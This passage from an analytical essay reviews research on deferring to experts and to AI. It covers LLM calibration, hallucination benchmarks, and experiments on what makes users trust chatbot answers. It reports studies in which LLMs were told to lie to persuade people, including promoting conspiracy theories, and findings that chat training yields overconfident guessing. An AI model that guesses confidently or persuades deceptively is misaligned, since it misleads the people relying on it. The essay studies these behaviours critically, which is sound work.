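Habryka agrees with much of this in principle but thinks people will often go wrong when they try it. One reason is that it's hard to choose the experts. Theologians mostly say that God exists, philosophers mostly say he doesn't, and philosophers who specialise in religion mostly say he does. Lewis concedes that people can pick whichever group gives the answer they wanted. Habryka also thinks that good habits of reasoning, such as making rough numerical estimates, matter more than years spent in a field. He would therefore give considerable weight to the view of a friend whose methods he knows to be good, even when professors whose methods he can't see disagree. Lewis suspects that people overrate their own friends, and asks to see the friends' record of predictions.

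Lewis and Habryka would both follow a forecaster with a good record over an intelligence analyst with higher status. They differ mainly over what to do when there is no record of accuracy, as is usually the case. Lewis's advice seems safer for most people on most subjects, because recognising good methods takes some skill and it is easy to mistake agreement for skill. Habryka's makes more sense for someone who has studied the experts' reasoning closely enough to find a specific mistake in it.

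Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, rejects modesty more firmly. He recalls Leopold Aschenbrenner asking why he wasn't moving his forecast for advanced AI towards the later dates that many smart people gave. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't consider those people his epistemic peers, meaning his equals at judging the question. He thinks many people find this very hard to say because it sounds like a claim to higher status.

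Yudkowsky's reply is compatible with giving equals equal weight, since he denied that they were his equals. But he needed a reason for thinking so besides the disagreement, or he would be like the friend at the horse race. He says he had already considered their arguments and found them wrong. Many forecasters, including Aschenbrenner, have since moved to much earlier dates, which is evidence for his judgment on this question. It is weaker evidence that immodesty is a good policy, because people remember the dissenters who turned out to be right.

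In a related dispute in 2022, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, argued that people gave too much weight to Yudkowsky's own estimates of the danger, because his record of dramatic predictions about technology was mixed. Richard Ngo, who also works on AI risk, replied that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record. Ngo thought deference on such large questions is useful mainly for deciding which ideas to take seriously, so the worth of a thinker's whole worldview matters more than whether their probabilities are well calibrated.

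Both can be right, because people defer for different purposes. An insurer who needs a probability should care about calibration and discrimination. A researcher looking for ideas to investigate might learn more from someone who is wrong nine times out of ten, if the tenth idea is important and nobody else has thought of it. But the worth of a worldview is much harder to measure than the accuracy of a set of forecasts. Tetlock's hedgehogs also made spectacular predictions that people remembered, so anyone who judges thinkers in Ngo's way still needs to count the big ideas that failed.

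### What a group loses when everyone copies

Deference can make each person who defers more accurate and still make the group less accurate. Suppose ten people estimate the same quantity, with independent errors that each have a variance of 4. The average of their estimates has an error variance of 0.4, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. Now suppose all ten copy an adviser whose error variance is 1. Each person becomes more accurate, but the group's average is now just the adviser's estimate, so its error variance rises from 0.4 to 1. If the adviser's error variance is really 9, the group's is 9 too.

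No one in the group was foolish to defer, since each person would have done worse alone. The loss occurs because they reported the adviser's estimate instead of their own. If they first write down their own estimates and then combine them with the adviser's, giving the adviser about 29% of the weight, the error variance falls to 0.29. Everyone can then use the combined estimate, which is more accurate than either the adviser's estimate or the average of the ten.

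Lewis and Habryka both see room for people to keep one opinion for exploring a subject and another for acting on it. A mathematics student who doubts a standard axiom may learn more by arguing with it than by accepting it, even if the student would bet on the textbook when forced to choose. People can hold both opinions as long as they make clear which one they are giving.

*Tools for deferring gracefully* points out that we already defer on most questions, so asking everyone to stop would be hopeless. It is more practical to ask people to say when they are repeating someone else's view. If ten colleagues ask the same LLM and each presents its answer as their own opinion, a newcomer will hear ten people agree and have no way of knowing that they all relied on one source.

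## How far the confidence of AI answers matches their accuracy

According to premise 4, AI answers sound more certain than their accuracy warrants. This matters when ten colleagues repeat one LLM's answer, because the answer may have been a guess and its wording may not have shown that. The premise is harder to test for LLMs than for Tetlock's experts, who gave each outcome a probability, because an LLM's "confidence" can refer to several things.

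### Internal, stated and conveyed confidence

An LLM writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If a question has four options labelled A to D, researchers can read off the probability of each letter as the model's internal confidence in that option. People who chat with an LLM rarely see this confidence, and it's harder to work out for answers in ordinary prose, because a model can word the same answer in many ways.

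Stated confidence is what a model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90%" or "very high". The model generates that reply like any other text, so it need not match the internal probability. Most readers see only how certain the wording sounds, and "The ship sank in 1912" sounds surer than "I think it was 1912". A model could give 1912 an internal probability of 55%, write "90%" when asked, and state the date without hedging.

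Researchers can score internal and stated confidence directly because both are numbers. Wording is much harder to score because, like Friedman's "could", it doesn't specify a probability.

### Why training rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking an LLM for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues trace them to both main stages of training.

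In the first stage, pretraining, developers fit a base model to a huge body of text. The model can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but birthdays follow no such pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. This is because the share of facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out.

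The proof in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Suppose someone uses a language model to sort a mixture of half true statements and half random errors. The proportion of errors in what the model writes will be at least roughly twice the proportion of statements it sorts wrongly. This holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. A well-calibrated model can still make these errors, since one that spreads its probability over many possible dates for an event will often write a wrong one.

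A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", and developers could encourage that in the second stage of training, post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant. But most tests of LLMs give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets four of them right by luck, and scores 64 despite giving 36 false answers.

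A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs c points and the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) points on average. That beats the zero points for abstaining only if:

p > c / (1 + c)

With no penalty for wrong answers, a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. A one-point penalty makes guessing worthwhile only if that chance is above 50%, a three-point penalty above 75%, and a nine-point penalty above 90%. With a one-point penalty, the model that abstained would still score 60, but the one that guessed would score 28. Kalai and colleagues want test makers to change how the main tests are scored, because a few separate tests of hallucination can't outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

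Pursuing high scores might lead developers to build models that guess, but the argument doesn't show how much of the guessing this causes. Another cause may be the human ratings that developers use in post-training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so training on their ratings can reward a model for sounding sure. The students who wanted to hire the overconfident financial adviser showed a similar preference for confidence.

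Some theorists think hallucination is unavoidable, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no LLM can be free of it on every possible input. But the proof doesn't justify any particular rate of false answers. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would be useless. A better model would abstain when its internal confidence is low, which requires that confidence to indicate how likely its answers are to be correct. *The System Hallucination Scale* provides some evidence that it does, reporting that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

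### What chat training does to calibration

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, a model now several generations old, OpenAI found that the base model was well calibrated but that post-training made its calibration worse. Later researchers disagreed about whether asking a model to state its confidence avoids this problem. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that chat models' stated percentages were better calibrated than their internal probabilities, while Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that stated percentages tended to be too high.

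Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on six newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, whose developers released both base and chat versions. They used MMLU, the exam questions that also appeared in the forecasting tournament. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bands by confidence, found the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps. The table gives the average calibration error over the six models, in percentage points.

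| How the researchers measured confidence | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Internal probability of each option | 6 | 22 |
| Internal probability of "true" when asked if an answer is right | 10 | 29 |
| Stated percentage | 39 | 61 |
| Verbal rating, from "very low" to "very high" | 34 | 50 |

Chat models were worse on every measure, although their accuracy was about five percentage points higher. Post-training therefore made the models more accurate but their confidence less trustworthy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran the chat models without the chat format to see whether the format explained the difference. The error in the first row grew by sixteen points, and the format accounted for less than three of them.

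The errors in the last three rows are large partly because the researchers asked about each of the four options separately. Three of the four are always wrong, so a model that rates every option as likely scores very badly. In the first row, the options' probabilities must add up to 100%. But the second and third rows use the same questions, and the stated percentages were much worse than the internal probabilities, the opposite of what Tian and colleagues found. Asking a chat model how sure it is may therefore lose information contained in its internal probabilities.

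### Confidence in an answer that appears as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The same answer appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation in one version and in the user's message in the other.

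Models gave higher ratings to answers that appeared as their own. The table shows the average gap in percentage points.

| Test | Internal probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Verbal rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, six models | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| MMLU without listed options, six models | 8 | 17 | 20 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), six models | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), six models | 9 | 8 | 11 |
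| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 8 | 11 | 22 |

The gap varied a lot between models. On the original MMLU questions, it was less than two points for the larger Llama model's stated percentages and 46 points for the larger Qwen model's verbal ratings. The ratings were also inconsistent. Only one of four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, depending on the measure, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own.

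This result is surprising because earlier research found that LLMs tend to agree with their users, which would produce the opposite gap. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model normally writes an answer only when it has a high probability, so an answer's presence in the model's own turn is a sign that it is right. This is reasonable up to a point. If a model is right 80% of the time, its own answers deserve about 80% confidence, while the accuracy of a user's suggestion is unknown.

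But the multiple-choice test probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary conversations, because the researchers placed all four options in the model's turn, including those it would never have chosen. This objection applies less to the questions without listed options, where calibration error was still 6 to 18 points higher for answers that appeared as the model's own. Someone who asks an LLM how sure it is of an answer it just gave should therefore expect a figure that is too high, and might get a more realistic one by presenting the answer as their own suggestion.

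The study measured stated confidence by having models choose from a list of seven ratings. It didn't test how certain their ordinary answers sound. A model might rate its confidence "very high" but write cautiously elsewhere, or choose a low rating and write with certainty.

### How often leading models guess

Whether a model answers at all is closer to what a reader sees. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this for current models. The test, run by a firm that compares AI systems, has 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software, and the models have to answer without tools such as web search. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right:

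Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

In late October 2026 the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

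The last figure is the share of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining, which differs from the share of its answers that are wrong. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, and ignore partly right answers. At a 59% rate, it answers about 24 of the other 40 questions wrongly and declines the rest, so about 24 of its 84 answers, or 28%, are wrong. The table does the same calculation for the other rates, assuming for illustration that every model gets 60% right.

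| Hallucination rate | Model with that rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | GPT-6.2 Astra | 23.6 | 28% |
| 50% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 25% |
| 11% | Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.4 | 7% |
| 4% | Gemini 4 Argon | 1.6 | 3% |

An answer from the model in the top row is about ten times as likely to be false as one from the model in the bottom row, though the two have equal knowledge. Real models also differ in knowledge. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%, while GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2.

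Whether a model that guesses less is more useful than one that gets more answers right depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes an older version of the test, on which GPT-6 Astra got 63% right with a 51% hallucination rate and Argon got 50% right with a 15% rate. That is about 19 wrong answers per 100 questions for Astra and 7.5 for Argon. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are almost equally useful. If it does twice as much harm, Argon is clearly better.

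The hallucination rate is an imperfect measure of overconfidence because it covers only questions that a model failed to answer correctly, so Dorst's warning about collecting people's mistakes applies here too. A model that is 90% sure of every answer and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but because it never abstains, its hallucination rate is 100%. The test's grades also don't record how sure an answer sounded, so a wrong answer with "probably" in it may count the same as a flat assertion.

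The rate also depends on the questions. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% when Artificial Analysis revised the test, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed.

Still, the large difference between Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same questions suggests that LLMs can avoid frequent guessing. Newer models don't always guess less, though. The rate rose from 50% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 4% for Google's Argon to 11% for Carbon. But leading models do much better on the test than they did when it came out in late 2025. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models then gave more right answers than wrong ones.

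Scoring may be changing too. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a 10% weight in the firm's overall index and avoiding wrong guesses 5%. That is a step towards what Kalai and colleagues asked for, although another test in the index, HLE-Diamond, requires models to give a confidence score but grades only whether the answer is right.

### Where confidence is warranted

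A more knowledgeable model can guess just as readily when it doesn't know the answer and still rarely mislead people. If it answers 95% of questions correctly, a 59% hallucination rate means it gives wrong answers to only about 3% of questions, the same share as a model that knows the answers to 60% and guesses at Argon's rate.

On many tasks, leading models are now at least that accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so if it stated every answer there with full confidence, it would be wrong one time in fifty. The model also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can explore an unfamiliar environment and solve the problems it finds there. For tasks like these, premise 4 is mostly false, and a model that hedged its answers would be underconfident.

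GPT-6 Astra got only 63% right on the older test of factual recall. Someone who learned to trust its answers by checking its mathematics would therefore trust it too much on obscure facts, at least when it can't look them up. Even knowing a question's subject may not be enough to judge how far to trust the answer. In a set of 70 research-level physics problems, seven leading models solved 30 in all five attempts, and Artificial Analysis now uses the other 40 as its hard set. A physicist might recognize which kind of problem they had asked about, but most other people would have to go by how the answer sounds.

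## What makes people trust an AI answer

Someone who can't judge an AI answer by its content still knows that it came from a machine and can see how long, fluent and friendly it is. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus reviews how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots pose a new problem. According to premise 5, users respond to how an answer sounds, and experiments support this for several surface cues. A cue is useful if it makes people trust right answers more than wrong ones, but one that makes them trust every answer more helps only people who were too suspicious to begin with.

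### A machine, a scientist and a warning

Psychologists compared trust in people with trust in formulas long before chatbots. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had also seen the model outperform the human. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, algorithm appreciation. Their participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then received advice. They moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

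The two results are compatible, because Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. People may expect a machine to be nearly perfect, and so lose more faith in it than in a person after the same mistake. But the machines in these experiments only produced forecasts or estimates. A chatbot writes paragraphs and can answer questions about them, so people may treat it differently.

In February 2024, researchers in Germany tested whether people trust the same information more from a chatbot or from a scientist. They asked 1,059 adults to imagine a friend who wanted to know whether to buy sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Everyone read the same information, but some thought it came from a chatbot called ChatAI and others from a human scientist. Participants thought the scientist was more objective and more trustworthy (5.64 against 5.11 on a seven-point scale), and found the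 information more credible when they thought it came from the scientist (5.38 against 4.96). The researchers had expected the chatbot to do better, because people might see a machine as free of personal bias. The gap in trustworthiness is about half a standard deviation, which is noticeable but not huge, and the chatbot still scored well above the midpoint of four. A 2024 meta-analysis by Wang and Huang also found that people rate text as slightly less credible when they think an AI wrote it.

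The experiment also tested how the text was displayed. Half of the participants watched it appear gradually, with typing indicators as in a live chat, and the others saw it all at once under headings. People rated the gradual version as more objective, regardless of who had supposedly written it. The display made about as much difference to this rating as replacing the chatbot with a scientist did. This is worrying because the way text appears on a screen is no evidence that its claims about sunscreen are true.

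In an earlier experiment with 508 adults, the same researchers tested a warning that ChatAI's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be poor. The warning had no significant effect on people's trust in the chatbot or on how credible they found its answer. It slightly lowered perceived objectivity, but the drop was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. More than half of the participants failed a question about whether they had seen such information, but excluding them didn't change the result. People's existing attitudes to chatbots were much more closely related to their ratings than the warning was.

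The chatbot's answer was accurate, so ignoring the warning did these participants no harm. A general warning also applies equally to every answer, so even people who took it seriously would have had no reason to doubt one more than another.

### What stated trust can show

These experiments measured trust but not reliance, and reliance may differ less between sources. Leib and colleagues found in 2024 that people followed an AI system's advice about as readily as a person's.

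Opinion surveys have the same limitation. They can show whether young people trust chatbots more than old people do, or whether trust is rising, but not whether people trust chatbots too much, because that depends on how accurate the answers are and what people do with them.

But stated trust is related to behaviour. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's suggested answer on the screen. The chatbot was right on three of them. Participants could question the chatbot further or search the web. Those who said afterwards that they trusted chatbots were more likely to choose the suggested answer whether it was right or wrong, so their trust had no clear effect on their overall accuracy.

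People can report more trust in AI when it misleads them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM. The researchers told the LLM to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions. People who heard the case for the theory rated the LLM as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against it. A company that judged its chatbot by these ratings would have preferred the version that promoted conspiracy theories.

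### How well readers can tell right answers from wrong ones

Readers could still judge answers well if right ones read differently from wrong ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people. Each participant saw 40 questions and an LLM's answers, most of which included explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants saw only the text, but the researchers also knew the model's internal confidence in each answer.

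In the first experiment, which used the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Their estimates were also much less calibrated than the models' internal confidence, a difference Steyvers and colleagues call the calibration gap. With GPT-3.5, people's estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better calibrated than others.

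The choice of questions may explain some of this overconfidence. To cover a wide range of internal confidence, the researchers included more questions on which the models had low confidence than a random sample would have. GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM 2 only 50%. Participants who expected the models to do as well as usual would have looked overconfident because of this selection, which is the kind of problem Dorst warns about.

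This doesn't explain why people were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table shows how often the models' internal confidence and the participants' estimates were higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%, and telling them apart perfectly would score 100%.

| Model | Model's internal confidence | People reading its explanations |
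|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 78% | 59% |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the columns the discrimination gap. The models contained useful information about which of their answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached the reader.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied whether the explanation began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. They also made the explanation long or short, or left it out and showed only the answer and how sure the model was. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34.

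People thought answers were most likely to be right when the wording expressed certainty and least likely when it expressed uncertainty. They also found longer explanations more convincing, although the length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated the right answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none. Both figures are slightly lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers varied the wording regardless of the model's actual confidence.

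Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They reanalyzed the second experiment, keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to fit, such as "not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In these cases people's estimates were much better calibrated, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though both gaps remained. So people can use an accurate signal of confidence, but confident wording misleads them when it has little to do with the model's internal confidence.

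But better estimates didn't lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't improve their choices, because a person who learns that answer B is doubtful still doesn't know whether to pick A, C or D, though outside an experiment they could look it up.

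These models are several generations old. Current ones make fewer mistakes on such questions, so people who accept every answer will do better now than these participants could have. But the length effect comes from how people read, and a more accurate model wouldn't necessarily remove it.

### Explanations that persuade

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that after a model writes an answer, it tends to write an explanation that makes the answer look right. If so, an explanation may be more an argument for the answer than an account of how the model reached it.

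*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested which kinds of explanation help people. The participants were high-school graduates, who each judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Four of the eight answers were right, and participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

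One group of 25 saw only the answers. A second also saw the reasoning trace, the text the model writes while working on a problem, and a third saw a summary of it. A fourth group read an argument that the answer was right, and a fifth read arguments both for and against it.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
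| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments lead people to accept answers whether they are right or wrong. The traces made people more willing to accept right answers and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, which is an improvement. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, but by only four percentage points. "False trust", which Palod and colleagues calculate as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest, at 47%, when people saw no explanation.

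The arguments for and against gave the most encouraging result, since people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with no explanation. But each percentage in the first two columns comes from about 100 judgments by 25 people, so even a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance. Palod and colleagues' concern gets some support from an earlier experiment they cite, by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations led people to rely more on both right and wrong answers, while showing sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

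Participants' sense that they understood the AI was unreliable. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided arguments after R1 produced its answers, so the arguments couldn't have been accounts of how R1 reached them. Yet participants said in 83% of cases that these arguments helped them understand how the AI got its answer, compared with about 57% for R1's own reasoning traces. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't. A confusing trace may have been a sign that R1 was having trouble with the question, and if so, a tidier explanation would have hidden that sign.

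### Fluency, conversation and warmth

LLMs write fluently whether or not they are right, so fluency is nearly useless for telling their good answers from their bad ones. How much fluency increases trust is less clear. In one experiment, people found text by an LLM clearer and more engaging than text by humans but didn't rate it as more competent or trustworthy, so people can apparently enjoy good prose without believing it more. It also made little difference whether the text appeared in a chatbot's interface or on a page that looked like Wikipedia.

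People seem to trust an AI answer more when the chatbot is conversational. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar at Penn State. They told 477 participants that the study was a test of a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and got a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The chatbot was more conversational for some participants than for others, and those who got the more conversational version found the false answers more credible.

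Most of them may still not have believed it, because a rating can rise and still be low. All the answers were false, so the experiment also can't show whether a conversational manner would have made people equally ready to believe true ones. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that conversation makes people less inclined to see a machine as lacking intuition or a human touch. That would reduce the chatbot's disadvantage against the scientist in the German experiment.

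Liao and Sundar also tested ways of encouraging people to check. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some could click a button to verify it, and some had to click the button before going on. The icon alone had no effect, much like the warning about ChatAI. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those given the choice clicked. Those who chose to click may have been more suspicious from the start. But unlike a general warning, the button gives people evidence about the particular answer they are reading.

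Warmth is distinct from chattiness. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants used a neutral chatbot and half used a warm one, which began its answers with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. The content was otherwise the same. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. Someone who would otherwise have agreed half the time would agree about two thirds of the time.

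Yazan and colleagues emphasise this effect on wrong answers because the effect on right answers was not quite statistically significant. But the two effects were almost the same size, so warmth probably makes people a little more inclined to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. This is uncertain, because the effect across all answers was not significant either, and warmth didn't clearly change how many questions people got right. The contrast between the chatbots may have been too weak to show a clearer effect, since participants found even the neutral one fairly warm.

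When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven participants mentioned its warmth, and four of them saw it as a reason for distrust. Yazan and colleagues take this as a sign that warmth affects people's trust without their noticing, but it could also mean that warmth hardly mattered.

Some evidence contradicts a simple link between a pleasant tone and misplaced trust. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less likely to fall for its errors. "Friendly" chatbots may seem to have opposite effects because politeness and warmth overlap but aren't the same. A polite assistant may hedge or leave room for disagreement, whereas one that praises the question and is very enthusiastic may make disagreement feel rude, though this is only a guess.

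People also differ greatly in how much they check AI answers. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. Neither the chatbot's correctness nor its warmth had a clear effect on whether people checked. Premise 5 is therefore too simple if it means that style decides when people check. Much of that decision seems to depend on habit and on what people already think of chatbots.

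Checking did not always help either. People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict. One question was which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The researchers counted Colombia as correct, but a Wikipedia list ranks Venezuela higher. People who consulted other AI tools more often got more questions right, but they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. The advantage may therefore have come from other traits of people who consult several tools, not from the extra consultation.

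### Which cues work like status

A source's status carries over from one judgment to the next. In the German experiment, the label "scientist" raised trust in an otherwise identical text. Readers trusted the text somewhat less when the label was "AI" than when it was "scientist". Neither label could help a reader choose between two answers from the same source, just as Friedman's fame doesn't help a reader decide which of his columns to believe.

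The length and confident wording of an AI answer work more like a financial adviser's confident manner. They can change with every answer, so they could in principle show which answers deserve more trust. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that wording would show this if it matched the model's internal confidence. Length is less promising, because a model can defend a wrong answer at length as easily as a right one.

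Warmth differs from status and confidence in that it may affect whether people think a source is on their side. The mother in Desmond's example doubted that the government physicians were on hers, and a friendly doctor might ease her suspicion without seeming more skilled. But a doctor's kindness is at least some evidence of how the doctor will treat her, while a developer can make a chatbot sound kind by adding a line to its instructions.

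None of these experiments varied how famous or popular an AI system was, which would be closer to prestige in Henrich and Gil-White's sense. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, gave models ranks and tested whether they deferred to each other. Two models separately rated the sentiment of a film review. Barkett then told each model the other's status and rating, and let it change its own rating. Barkett counted how often a model moved its rating towards its partner's.

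The labels had a large effect when both models were copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. The copy labelled "junior trainee" moved towards its partner in 59% of trials, while the copy labelled "senior expert and team leader" did so in 24%. Barkett then paired GPT-4.1-nano with a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo.

| Who had the senior label | Stronger model moved towards its partner | Weaker model moved towards its partner |
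|---|---|---|
| The stronger model | 37% | 78% |
| The weaker model | about 75% | about 75% |

Barkett concludes that capability outweighs status, because the weaker model gave way about equally often under either label and a senior title never let it dominate the stronger one. This describes the weaker model fairly, but the stronger model gave way half as often when it had the senior label, so status still had a large effect on it. The two models also differ in more than capability. The weaker one, GPT-3.5-turbo, may change its ratings easily whoever its partner is.

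These models were small and old by current standards. The sentiment of a film review is also partly a matter of opinion, so the experiment can't show whether deferring made the ratings better or worse. If the same thing happens on questions with right answers, calling a model the senior expert could make it ignore a correction it would otherwise have accepted, so developers who have several models check one another's work should be careful with titles.

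## Whether feedback, stakes and expertise correct misplaced trust in AI

According to the second half of premise 5, users seldom get feedback that would correct their trust in AI. This matters only if they would learn from such feedback. Participants in Sah and colleagues' study did learn, but their advisers gave only a weight estimate and a level of confidence. An LLM can also argue for its answer, so people might keep trusting it even after they have seen it fail.

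### An assistant that is never right

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. People first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were of each answer. One question asked whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. In the first two experiments, people got about half the questions right, no better than chance. Each person then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window and could change their answer after each conversation.

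In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

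In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt very unsure about, and the adviser was right on it about half the time. In the third, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong. The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Fifth question | Feedback after each conversation | Adviser always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
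|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant sure and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Participant sure and correct (experiment 3) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

People who got feedback followed the good assistant much more than the bad one, while people who got none followed both about equally. The gap in the last row is small enough to be due to chance, so it doesn't show that anyone preferred the bad assistant.

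The 67% who gave up a correct answer were not foolish to trust the assistant. They had just seen it be right four times out of four, including twice when they had confidently disagreed with it. Nobody could have expected from that record that the fifth question was a trap.

The 61% in the first row is harder to defend. These people had seen the assistant fail four times running, and afterwards they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. But they were only about 21% sure of their own answers, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of people this unsure would have switched by chance. Feedback had clearly reduced the assistant's influence but not eliminated it.

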